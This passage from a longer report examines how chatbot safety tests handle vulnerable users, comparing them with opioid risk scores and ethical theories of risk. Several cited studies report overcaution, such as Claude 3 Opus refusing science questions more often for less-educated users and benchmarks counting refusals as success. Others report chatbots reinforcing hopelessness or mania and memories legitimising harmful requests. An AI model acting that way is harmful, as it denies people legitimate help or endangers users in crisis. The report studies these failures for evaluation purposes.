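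Such a model would impose a blanket restriction. It would refuse to tell a man once convicted of arson how to light a campfire, and U-SafeBench would count the refusal as a success. The benchmark also classifies responses only as refusing or fulfilling, so it can't reward an answer that helps while warning about the danger. The low scores show that most of these models largely ignored the profiles, which is worrying when the danger is real, but they don't show how often refusing would have been the best response.

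### Testing whole conversations

A test of single answers can't show what happens when a user returns to the same fear ten times in one evening. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play vulnerable users in conversations of up to ten exchanges with nine chatbots. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. Each also had one of six aims, such as getting reassurance or relying on the chatbot emotionally. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations three times with every chatbot, making 810 conversations.

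The chatbots behaved worst with users who had psychosis or mania and best with those who had OCD, and their behaviour tended to get worse as conversations went on. Psychologically healthy simulated users with the same six aims got significantly better responses, so the aims alone don't explain the failures. "Mental illness" is too broad a category for this kind of test. Users with OCD were usually at low risk, but their risk rose when they wanted to depend on the chatbot or plan something risky.

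Much of the danger came from behaviour that would help other people. Enthusiasm about a new plan encourages most users, but it can spur on someone in a manic episode who has barely slept. A developer can't find this kind of harm by searching for forbidden phrases, because the same words may help one user and harm another.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also checked their AI judge against 27 clinicians, which Kempermann and colleagues had not done. The correlation between the judge's ratings and a clinician's was 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.41 between two clinicians. The judge was therefore about as reliable as another clinician, but the clinicians didn't agree closely with each other about which replies were concerning.

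Because the simulated users were trying to provoke failures, the results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Claude models also played the users and judged the replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was rated safest. When the researchers used GPT-5 for both roles, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for concerning behaviour rose from 1.02 to 1.9 out of 10. That was still better than the 3.02 the runner-up had received from the Claude judge, but the choice of judge can change a score considerably.

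*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* compares how companion apps and general-purpose chatbots respond to users who have suicidal thoughts but no plan, and to users who have begun to plan. An AI model played six characters, from teenagers to an elderly widow, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. An AI judge flagged harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing hopeless beliefs, and protective behaviour, such as referring the user to crisis support.

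| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "bully" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "best friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Grok is a general-purpose chatbot, but its results were closer to those of the companion apps. A law that covered only products sold as companions would not apply to it.

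Averaging over the two stages also hides how the models' behavior changed between them. From the first stage to the second, the share of GPT-5.5's conversations with five or more harmful flags fell from 23.3% to 10.0%, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. Replika's average number of harmful flags per conversation tripled, from 6 to 18. Testing Grok or Replika only at the earlier stage would underestimate the danger to people closest to acting.

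A chatbot could recognise a crisis and still be unsafe. Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of conversations, more often than the companion apps did, but still performed badly. The companion apps often responded without judgement, but they referred users to crisis support far less often than the general-purpose chatbots did (5.4% vs. 82.9%).

Six experts reviewed the judge's definitions of harmful and protective behaviour, but not how it applied them. Some of the change between stages may come from the judge reacting to more explicit messages. All the characters were in crisis and lived in Singapore, so the study can't show how much worse these apps are for suicidal users than for others, or whether the results would be the same elsewhere.

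### Real conversations over four weeks

Simulated users may not behave like real ones, so *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 47,000 messages from real conversations. Some came from Character.AI and Replika users who donated their chats, and others from an experiment in which 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 every week for four weeks. The researchers sorted users' messages by the kind of vulnerability they showed and chatbots' replies by type, then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply to each kind of message.

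GPT-4.1 tended to give advice when users described inner distress, whereas Replika tended to ask questions. Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1's chance of answering inner distress with a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week, and its chance of setting a boundary, disagreeing or referring the user elsewhere rose by about 4 points a week. Almost all of that rise came from boundaries and referrals. Chu and colleagues had repeated conversations only for GPT-4.1, so they couldn't test whether the companion apps changed in the same way.

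The researchers also had users' answers to questionnaires about depression, anxiety and loneliness. When users described a distressing event, GPT-4.1 was 27 percentage points less likely to ask a follow-up question of those who had scored high on these questionnaires. When users described inner distress, Replika was 26 percentage points more likely to ask high-scoring users a question. The researchers call these differences exploratory because some groups were small.

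A test that counts every referral as a success would rate GPT-4.1 as safer after the four-week change. But a man who has described his loneliness every week may just notice that the chatbot has stopped asking about it. The study measured replies, not how users fared afterwards, so it can't show whether the change helped them.

### How this differs from group fairness

Group fairness measures also compare results across groups, but most of them concern how often a system makes errors rather than what the errors do to people. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (2022), define the main ones. For a model that flags patients at risk of an illness, they are:

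- Demographic parity: the model flags the same share of every group.
- Equalized odds: among people who will fall ill, it flags the same share of every group, and the same holds among people who won't.
- Predictive parity: the same share of flagged people fall ill in every group.
- Group calibration: when the model predicts a 10% risk, 10% of those people fall ill, whichever group they belong to.

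A chatbot could have the same error rate for every group of users and still harm some groups much more than others. Suppose 2% of its answers to each group are unsafe, and an unsafe answer lowers an ordinary user's wellbeing by 1 unit and a suicidal user's by 50. For every 100 answers, ordinary users lose 2 units and suicidal users lose 100. Suicidal users may therefore need the chatbot to treat them differently.

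Pfohl and colleagues argue that developers of a medical model should instead aim for the greatest net benefit in each group from the decisions doctors make with it. Suppose a preventive drug is worth taking for anyone whose risk of illness is above 10%. Groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and everyone's risk is either 20% or 5%. The risk is 20% for 500 people in group A but only 100 in group B. The model predicts these risks correctly, and doctors give the drug to everyone with a 20% risk.

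Each person gets the right decision, but the error rates differ widely between the groups. Doctors treat 400 of the 875 people in group A who would have stayed healthy without treatment (46%), compared with 80 of 935 in group B (9%). The model therefore looks unfair when judged by equalized odds.

Net benefit, calculated much as Hastings and colleagues did for refusing opioids, gives a different picture. For a treatment threshold *t*, it is

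true positives − false positives × *t* / (1 − *t*).

With a threshold of 10%, one needless treatment cancels a ninth of the good done by one needed treatment. Group A's net benefit is therefore 100 − 400/9, or about 56 per 1,000 people. Doctors would have to refuse the drug to about four fifths of group A's high-risk members to bring the group's rate of needless treatment down to group B's 9%. That would reduce group A's net benefit to about 10 per 1,000, and nobody in group B would gain.

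Pfohl and colleagues tested real models that estimate the risk of heart disease, which doctors use to decide who should take statins. They similarly found that training the models to meet fairness criteria typically gave no group a greater net benefit than ordinary training with a well-chosen threshold. Their argument assumes that researchers measure outcomes equally well in every group, and their calculation for statins assumes that the drug cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion. Nobody has established that comparable assumptions hold for chatbots. For example, nobody records whether a conversation stopped someone from phoning a friend, the way hospitals record heart attacks.

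*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) describes another approach, judging a model by how well it performs for the group it serves worst. This would have caught the update that doubled unsafe answers to depressed users. But if the test measures only harm, a company can improve its result by having the model refuse to talk to depressed users at all.

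### The help that refusals take away

Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, point out that tests of child safety commonly treat refusal as the safe response, though it can be another obstacle for a young person already reluctant to seek help. In their study, 19 practitioners, including social workers, therapists and psychologists, read chatbots' replies to simulated messages from young people in trouble. They preferred replies that explained the risk, asked about the situation and directed the young person to someone they trusted. They thought some replies that looked acceptable on the surface could be harmful.

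The practitioners gave professional judgements about invented messages, and they didn't always agree. But they know what happens after a teenager asks an adult for help and gets turned away, and a test based on forbidden content leaves that out.

Models can also refuse most often to answer people who have fewer other sources of information. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, with or without a short description of the person asking. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the user was described as a less educated, non-native English speaker, compared with 3.61% when there was no description. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase in refusals, but all three models answered the misconception questions less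 accurately when the user was described as less educated.

These models are old, and the researchers warn that their caricatured descriptions of users may have exaggerated the results. The method is still useful because it shows that Claude could answer the same questions for other people. A safety test would normally find no problem, since a refusal to answer a science question contains nothing dangerous.

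### What a two-sided test would report

A fairer test would report all three parts of net benefit for each group: benefit, harm and the outcome without the system. Suppose a company compares an open version of its chatbot with a cautious one that often ends emotional conversations. The figures are invented and are in units of wellbeing per user.

| Users | Version | Benefit | Harm | Outcome without the chatbot | Net benefit |
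|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-connected | Open | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Well-connected | Cautious | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Isolated | Open | 12 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Isolated | Cautious | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A test that scored only harm would favour the cautious version for both groups. But switching to it would leave each isolated user 4 units worse off and the others no better off. If the chatbot were keeping isolated users from a counsellor who would bring them 7 units, both versions would leave them worse off than seeing the counsellor would. The company should also report severe harms separately, because an average harm of 6 could mean mild harm to everyone or a catastrophe for a few.

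None of the tests described here reports all three figures, although several measure some of the help. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* counts protective behaviour, but it gives a conversation its better overall rating whenever the judge finds nothing harmful, even if the chatbot did nothing useful. Weilnhammer and colleagues rate therapeutic quality, among other things, but their ratings describe the chatbot's replies and not the effects of those replies.

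*HelpBench* (2026) scores the advice that models give to honest users with privacy, safety and security problems, and finds that about one in ten responses fails. It doesn't measure whether people are safer after following the advice. *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models* (Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2025) measured both safety and usefulness, and found that models performed differently when told the user's identity. But it measured safety on unsafe requests and usefulness on other tasks, so the two scores can't show whether a particular conversation did someone more good than harm.

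Cha and colleagues asked practitioners whether each reply would leave the young person better off, worse off or much the same. A benchmark could fill part of the gap by asking clinicians this question about every reply, including refusals, and reporting the answers for each group. Refusals would then no longer automatically count as safe.

That would still be an estimate, and could not replace trials in which some participants have no chatbot. A company could collect some of the evidence by introducing each new safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its users first, then comparing the two halves' wellbeing. This would measure the safeguard's effect but not the chatbot's overall effect. To report the results by vulnerability, the company would also have to know which of its users are vulnerable.

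## Detecting users at risk and adapting the system's response

A company that wants to treat vulnerable users differently has to identify them, often only from what they type. Adapting the response takes four steps. A person gives some signal of need or risk, a classifier (software that sorts cases into categories) labels the signal as a warning or not, the system changes its response, and somebody reviews whether the change helped. Doctors who use opioid risk scores follow the same steps, with prescriptions and diagnoses as the signals.

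A chatbot can fail to detect that a user is at risk, or detect it and respond badly. Suppose a man who talks to a chatbot every night mentions that he has given away his dog and stopped cooking. He hasn't mentioned suicide, so a classifier that looks for explicit threats will miss him. *Chatbots are becoming mental health tools before they are ready* (Nolan, 2026) describes tests by mpathic, a company founded by clinical psychologists, in which leading models usually caught direct suicide threats but were less reliable with indirect signs such as withdrawal, hopelessness or remarks about dieting. A classifier can also wrongly flag a novelist who is writing a death scene. Even after a correct flag, the chatbot may give the man the number of a helpline he has already tried. The chatbot company's reviewers can see what the chatbot replied, but not what he did after he closed the app.

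The losses compound from step to step. Suppose 70% of people at risk give a recognisable signal, the classifier catches 90% of those, and the response helps half of the people it reaches. The system then helps 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 32%, of the people at risk. A perfect classifier would raise that only to 35%.

### Why most flags are wrong

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The identical figure for heightened emotional attachment is a separate measurement. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still used the October 2025 estimate of suicidal planning or intent in September 2026.

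Among a million users, 0.15% is 1,500 people. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of those people, and a specificity of 99%, meaning it leaves 99% of everyone else unflagged.

| | Shows signs | Doesn't show signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags are right, or about 12%. The detector wrongly flags only 1% of users who are not at risk, but there are so many of them that they make up most of the people it flags. For half the flags to be right at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to reach about 99.865%. A company can get closer to that by flagging only the most alarming messages, but it will then miss more people in danger. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and says it has to accept some false alarms.

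OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million in February. At that size, 0.15% is about 1.35 million people, and the detector in the example would wrongly flag about 9 million others every week. If the errors were random each week, about 41% of ordinary users would be wrongly flagged at least once in a year. But the same people, such as crime writers and nurses, would probably be wrongly flagged repeatedly.

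Even a correct flag shows only that someone has said something alarming, not that they will attempt suicide or that the chatbot has made an attempt more likely.

### What a weak flag can justify

Hastings and colleagues' rule for refusing opioids applies here too. Responding to every flag does more good than harm when

cost of a wrong flag / gain from a right flag < 1,350 / 9,985,

which is about 0.135. A response that brings 5 units of wellbeing to someone in danger is therefore worthwhile if it costs everyone else it reaches less than about 0.68 units each.

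With invented figures, here is how two responses compare for the million users.

| Response | Gain per right flag | Cost per wrong flag | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask how the user is and offer a crisis number | 5 | 0.1 | gain of about 5,750 |
| Suspend the account | 5 | 4 | loss of about 33,200 |

The table overstates the benefit of suspension because it assumes that everyone in danger gains from losing the chatbot. If the man has nobody else to talk to, suspending his account may leave him worse off.

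People's answers to a gentle question can also serve as a second check. Suppose this check recognises 90% of those in danger and clears 95% of the others. It would leave 1,215 correct flags and about 500 wrong ones, so 71% would now be correct. That could justify a more intrusive response, such as contacting a relative. The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated errors. This is optimistic, because a person who hides their distress from the first check may also hide it from the second.

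### Opioid risk scores in the clinic

American clinics have used automated risk scores for years. The best known is NarxCare, which Kilby imitated to study whether such scores identify the right patients. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* reports that 52 of the 54 US prescription-monitoring programmes have adopted it, though other published counts are lower. Anson writes in *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has 'Too Many False Alarms'* that pharmacy chains including CVS and Walmart also use it.

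In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild the NarxCare score from a technical description that its maker, Bamboo Health, released in 2023. The score relies on facts such as how many doctors and pharmacies a patient has used and how high their doses have been. Bamboo Health reported a precision of 75%, meaning three quarters of the people its model flagged were true cases. The rebuilt models had a precision of 1% to 32% on California's prescription records and a large set of insurance claims.

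Wang and colleagues warn that the comparison is imperfect. Bamboo Health's model predicted deaths from accidental overdose, while theirs predicted other outcomes, such as starting treatment for opioid addiction. The company may also use steps it hasn't published.

The base rate could also explain part of the gap. Bamboo Health trained its model on about 5,000 people who had died of an overdose and 500,000 who hadn't, a ratio of 1 to 100. If it calculated the 75% on that sample, and one in 1,000 real patients died of an overdose, only about 23% of the model's flags would be right.

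Nobody outside the company can settle the matter, and American law has not required NarxCare to pass a regulator's review before doctors use it. *Are Treatment Services Ready for the Use of Big Data Analytics* finds no evidence that NarxCare is safe or reduces overdose deaths. In 2023 a policy group asked the Food and Drug Administration to take it off the market, but Anson reports that the agency rejected the petition on procedural grounds.

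Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many American patients, introduced its own opioid risk score in 2019. The first outside evaluation, *External validation of Epic’s risk of opioid abuse and overdose model* (Hooker, Rossom and colleagues, 2026), followed 704,764 primary care patients in three health systems for a year. The score marked 2,665 of them as high risk, and 185 of those (7%) had an overdose or a new diagnosis of opioid use disorder. So did 2,177 of the patients marked as low risk.

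The score has some predictive value, since flagged patients had about 20 times the average risk. When comparing a patient who had a bad outcome with one who didn't, it ranked the first as higher risk about 82% of the time. But the cutoff for "high risk" was so strict that it caught only 8% of the patients who came to harm. In Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*, Hooker said that medical records contain little about people's social circumstances, which may matter more. The score also leaves out patients who already have opioid use disorder, even though they can overdose too, because a new diagnosis is one of the outcomes it predicts.

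A newer model from Florida updates each patient's risk every three months. Al Faysal and colleagues developed it with the records of 182,083 adults who had started opioids, setting some records aside to test it. The 10% of patients with the highest scores included about 68% of those who developed opioid use disorder in the following three months. But only 3.26% of this group developed the disorder, so a clinic would have to assess about 31 flagged patients to find one case.

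When the researchers tried the model on patients of a Pennsylvania health system, its chance of ranking a pair of patients correctly fell from 88% to 76%. The model is still useful at that level, but the drop shows why a clinic should test a model on its own patients before relying on it. Back pain and other pain conditions were among the strongest predictors, so a doctor who refused opioids to everyone the model flagged would refuse them to many of the people with the most reason to want them. The study used old records, so it did not affect any patient's care.

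### What happened to flagged patients

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial at the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for US military veterans. Its STORM software predicts which opioid patients will have an overdose or a suicide-related event within a year. In 2018 the VHA told its medical centres to have a team of clinicians review the care of patients in the top 1% of predicted risk. It then extended the requirement to the top 5%, on dates it assigned to the centres at random.

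The trial compared patients between the top 1% and the top 5% before and after the review requirement was extended to them. The share who received a review rose from 4% to 30%. Recorded overdoses, falls and other serious events didn't clearly change, but the odds of dying within about four months were 22% lower after adjustment for changes over time and differences between patients. Before adjustment, the death rates were almost the same, at 6.7% without the requirement and 6.9% with it. The result is encouraging but needs repeating, partly because the researchers added deaths as an outcome after the trial had begun.

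A flag in this trial didn't usually lead to a patient losing their opioids. *Impact of Mandated Case Review Policy on Opioid Discontinuation and Mortality* (Li, Barr and colleagues, 2023) examined the 10,685 patients in the trial who were on long-term opioids. When case review was required, these patients were 11 percentage points less likely to come off opioids and 3.3 percentage points less likely to die. A team that has to write a plan for a patient may find it harder to simply stop the prescription.

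Patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder had 74% higher odds of dying within 90 days at centres where the wider requirement applied, although the true figure could be anywhere from 6% to 187%. The increase was largest among patients who had been taking prescribed opioids before the diagnosis and received none afterwards. Darius Rastegar, a physician who reviewed the finding, suggests that rapid tapers and a lack of support may have contributed. The pattern fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because anyone who died soon after diagnosis would also have received no further prescriptions.

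Another trial tested software that recommends treatment. *Clinical Decision Support System for Primary Care of Opioid Use Disorder* (2025) covered 10,891 patients who had opioid use disorder, a recent overdose or a high risk score. Clinics that received recommendations for each patient ordered naloxone for 1.4% of patients, compared with 0.7% at the other clinics, and ordered or referred patients for addiction treatment more often (14.0% vs. 9.4%). Their patients didn't spend more days on treatment, and overdoses and deaths didn't differ between the two groups. Doctors apparently didn't act on the advice often enough, or for long enough, to change patients' outcomes.

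Outside these trials, most of the evidence consists of complaints. Wang and colleagues refer to mounting reports of patients who couldn't get pain treatment because of their scores. Lynn Webster, a pain specialist, told Anson that overestimating risk can lead to forced tapers and abandonment, which could cause overdoses, but nobody has counted how often this happens.

Dropping a patient because of a NarxCare score could also make that patient look more dangerous to the next clinic. The patient has to find another doctor, and the score counts the number of doctors a patient has seen.

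*Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges* describes a planned trial that will assign primary care practices to usual care, a risk flag alone, or a flag with prompts that make doctors choose a course of action and justify it. The trial could separate the effect of the flag from the effect of the prompts.

### What happens when a chatbot user seems distressed

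OpenAI has published details of several responses to distress in ChatGPT, and they become more intrusive as the apparent danger grows.

The mildest response is to change what the chatbot says. OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians to train ChatGPT to calm users down, avoid endorsing delusions and encourage contact with other people. It also added reminders to take a break in long sessions. Since September 2025, it has moved some conversations to a different model when it detects acute distress. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that these are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and, according to the company, apply its safety rules more consistently. ChatGPT also gives users the numbers of local crisis lines.

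Some danger becomes visible only over several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. If the man had written on Monday that he wanted to die and asked on Thursday about the effects of his sleeping pills, such a note could help the chatbot connect the two.

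The most intrusive response is to alert someone else. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how adults can nominate a contact, who must accept the role within a week. If software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then aim to review the case in under an hour. If they agree the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message that says self-harm came up and suggests checking in, without quoting the conversation.

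This sequence suits a detector that is often wrong, because a human check comes before the alert and the user has agreed to it in advance. But the user has to set it up before a crisis, and NPR warns that setup may be hard for someone already in one. The most isolated users may have nobody to nominate.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT replies falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% rarer in sensitive conversations. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated ChatGPT than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so the scores depend partly on who grades the answers. In OpenAI's May 2026 tests of the safety summaries and related training, safe responses became 50% more frequent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and 39% more frequent when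 the warning signs were spread across separate conversations.

These are substantial improvements in ChatGPT's replies. But OpenAI designed the tests and set the standards, and none of the figures measures whether users felt better, called a crisis line or survived. Both opioid trials measured deaths as well as doctors' actions, and in the second, doctors ordered treatment more often but there was no measurable difference in deaths. Better replies from ChatGPT could likewise leave users' outcomes unchanged.

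### How adaptation can backfire

A safety response can hurt the person it is supposed to protect. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions in November 2025 for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*. One said that when ChatGPT switched to a safety response, its tone changed, a blue badge appeared, and the user "felt stigmatized just for having a feeling". The switch seemed like a punishment to this user, who later filed a disability discrimination complaint against OpenAI. Another said that filters had interrupted a conversation about female sexual health. A third preferred the fixed disclaimers in Google's Gemini, which give a warning without changing how the chatbot talks.

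Eom and colleagues recruited from Reddit forums about AI companions, so the interviews can't show how common these reactions are, but they suggest that a wrong flag can do more harm than the small inconvenience in the example above. If each wrong flag reduced wellbeing by 1 unit instead of 0.1, the gentle response would lose about 3,200 units overall instead of gaining 5,750. The wording and tone of a response can therefore determine whether it is worth giving to everyone the detector flags.

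People may also stop telling a chatbot how they feel if it can alert others. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot in 2024, but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. She died by suicide. She might have told the chatbot *because* it would tell nobody. If so, a rule requiring it to alert someone could have kept her silent there too, though her story can also be read as an argument for such a rule.

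Suppose a gentle response brings each person it reaches 10 units of wellbeing, and an automatic alert to a relative would bring 15. If a share *q* of people in danger stop confiding in the chatbot because of the alerts, the alerts do better only when

15(1 − *q*) > 10,

or when fewer than a third go silent. Nobody has published an estimate of *q*. A feature that people choose for themselves, like Trusted Contact, should keep it low, since anyone who dislikes the idea can leave it switched off.

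Detection also reduces privacy, because software has to analyse intimate conversations and staff may read some of them. With the detector in the example, about 88% of the conversations sent to reviewers would come from people who showed no signs of suicidal planning. Safety summaries create a further record, which can be wrong. In OpenAI's own tests, they scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note that a user had planned to hurt someone could make the chatbot respond more cautiously to them in unrelated conversations.

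Many users don't expect to control any of this. Several people Eom and colleagues interviewed saw the loss of privacy as inevitable or as an acceptable trade-off. That isn't informed agreement because, as one interviewee pointed out, people can't really consent when they don't know what data a company collects.

Giving a model more information about a user can make it less safe. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced PS-Bench, a test that gives models harmful requests with and without memories of the user's earlier conversations. The memories cover harmless topics such as hobbies, work and future plans, yet they made harmful answers more common in every combination of the five models and five systems for storing and retrieving memories that the researchers tested.

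| Model | Harmful answers without memories | Harmful answers with memories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% to 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% to 30.9% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 1% to between 20% and 40% for requests about self-harm. The researchers call the problem "intent legitimation". A memory supplies an innocent reason for a request, so the model answers when it would otherwise have refused. For example, a model with a stored memory that someone goes hiking may treat a dangerous question about fire as one about campfires.

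When the researchers added conversations about a theme such as depression, loneliness or money trouble to the system's memory, harmful answers increased mainly for requests related to that theme. This is worrying for vulnerable users, because if someone often talks about depression, the system will have many memories that match a dangerous question about self-harm.

In the PENGUIN tests, by contrast, information about the user improved models' answers. The profiles listed the user's difficulties, and most of the questions were harmless in themselves, so the extra facts gave the models reasons to be careful. Safety summaries will probably work more like these profiles, because they record warning signs and OpenAI trains ChatGPT to respond to them cautiously. But a chatbot with both kinds of memory may receive a warning and an innocent explanation at the same time. Guo and colleagues found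 that making the system check whether a memory was making a request seem acceptable removed much of the danger. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the size of the effect may have changed.

### When most of the harm falls outside the high-risk group

Even a careful response to flagged users may prevent little of the total harm. In 1985 the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued that a large number of people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. Treating the people in most danger may be right for each of them and still not prevent most cases. Rose therefore recommended also lowering risk slightly across the whole population, for example by reducing the salt in everyone's food.

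Epic's score marked about 702,000 patients as low risk. Only 0.3% of them had a bad outcome, but they accounted for 92% of all cases. Simple rules can also miss most cases. *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial* notes that the criteria used by Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, missed 70% of the members who overdosed.

The number of at-risk people a score misses depends on how many people it flags. In *Risk factors for the development of opioid use disorder*, a Swedish national study of people given a first opioid prescription, the highest-scoring tenth included nearly 60% of those who developed the disorder.

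| Score | Who counts as high risk | Share of all cases in that group | Share of that group who become cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic | Top 0.4% | 8% | 7% |
| Swedish score | Top 10% | Nearly 60% | 7% |
| Florida model | Top 10% | 68% | 3% |

The studies measured different outcomes over different periods, so the table can't show which score is best. But it shows that Rose's objection is much weaker when a clinic can act on a tenth of its patients. More than nine in ten of those patients won't become cases, so the clinic should offer them something like naloxone or an extra appointment rather than refuse them treatment.

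Suppose a chatbot has a million users. The 1,500 who show explicit signs of suicidal planning each have a 10% chance of being seriously harmed by it, and everyone else has a 0.1% chance. That makes 150 expected harms in the first group and about 1,000 in the second. A detector that catches 90% of the first group could prevent at most 135 harms. A design change that cuts everyone's risk by a fifth would prevent about 230. If everyone else's risk were only 0.01%, the design change would prevent about 50 harms, and the detector would be the better choice.

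Nobody knows whether harm is concentrated among a few identifiable users or spread more widely. Suicides may be concentrated among people who explicitly say they are planning one, although some will give only indirect signs, such as giving away a dog. Emotional dependence is probably more widespread, and a companion chatbot that never pleads with users to stay protects people no classifier would identify.

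Rose's argument doesn't support every measure that covers everyone. Cutting the salt in bread is a very small burden for each person, while a ceiling on opioid doses is no burden for most patients but a heavy one for a few.

Nicole Fitzgerald, a public health researcher at Columbia University, draws a similar distinction in Filter. Some cities test wastewater for traces of drugs to learn when a dangerous supply has arrived. If the alarm is false, health workers hand out some naloxone that nobody needed, whereas a patient wrongly flagged by a risk score can lose their pain treatment.

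## Consent, paternalism and fairness when gain and harm fall on the same people

A company could know every user's risk exactly and still not know whether it may let a few users come to serious harm so that many can benefit. Suppose the chatbot in the earlier worked example gives each of 1,000 high-need users a 5% chance of a breakdown. Each user has an expected gain of 5 units of wellbeing compared with having no access, but about 950 will end up 10 units better off and about 50 will end up 90 units worse off. Nobody can tell beforehand who the 50 will be. Assume for now that nobody has built a safer version.

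### Trade-offs within one life and between lives

Most people would accept a painful operation that gave them years of better health, because the person who suffers is also the person who gains. *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons* (Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey, 2012) argues that similar reasoning applies to a gamble, even though the person gets only the gain or only the loss. Its example is Albert, a ten-year-old with poor sight. If a stranger leaves him alone, he has an even chance of gaining full sight or losing some of the sight he has, and the possible loss is no larger than the possible gain. The stranger can tell Albert that the gamble was worth taking for his own sake.

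Now suppose Albert faces only the risk of the loss, and another boy, Bob, has only the chance of the gain. The odds and amounts are the same as before, but the stranger would now be leaving Albert at risk for Bob's sake, which is much harder to justify to Albert.

Before they start, all the chatbot users are like Albert in the first case, since each has a chance of gain and a risk of loss. A year later they are two groups, and a regulator who allowed access has let 50 people suffer under a rule that benefited 950 others. Philosophers disagree about which description should decide whether the regulator allows access.

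### Prospects and outcomes

The disagreement is clearest in contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is right if one could justify it to everyone it affects. Contractualists compare the strongest objection that any one person has to each option, rather than adding up small objections from many people. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) describes two ways of measuring an objection. Johann Frick measures it by a person's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out. Critics such as Rüger measure it by what happens to whoever ends up worst affected, even if nobody can name that person in advance.

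| How to measure objections | Strongest objection to access | Strongest objection to refusing access | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| By prospects | None, since everyone expects to gain | An expected loss of 5 units | Allow |
| By outcomes | A loss of 90 units | A loss of 10 units | Refuse |

Frick's defence uses the example of a virus that will kill a million children without a vaccine. One vaccine would certainly save every child but paralyse one of each child's legs. Another has a 99.9% chance of protecting each child completely and otherwise fails, so about 1,000 children would die. Rüger values a life in full health at 10, a life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. The riskier vaccine then has an expected value of 9.99 for each child, compared with 8 for the safer one. Any parent thinking only of their own child would choose the riskier vaccine, and whoever chose it for everyone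 could truthfully tell each family that it was the best choice for their child.

Rüger replies with an example in which a villain has put 26 hostages in separate boxes and makes you choose where he shoots. If he shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass, the person inside dies. If he shoots at the other 25, their thicker glass stops the bullets, but splinters scar the hostages and reduce their wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. If you can see who is in the weak box, you should save that person under contractualism. If nobody knows who is in which box, each hostage's expected wellbeing is slightly higher when the villain shoots at the weak box (9.62 vs. 9.52), so under Frick's approach you should let him kill one person to spare the other 25 from scars. With 19 others you should save that person, and with 21 you shouldn't, although the harm to each person is the same. Rüger objects that this lets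 small harms to many people outweigh a death, which contractualists set out to avoid.

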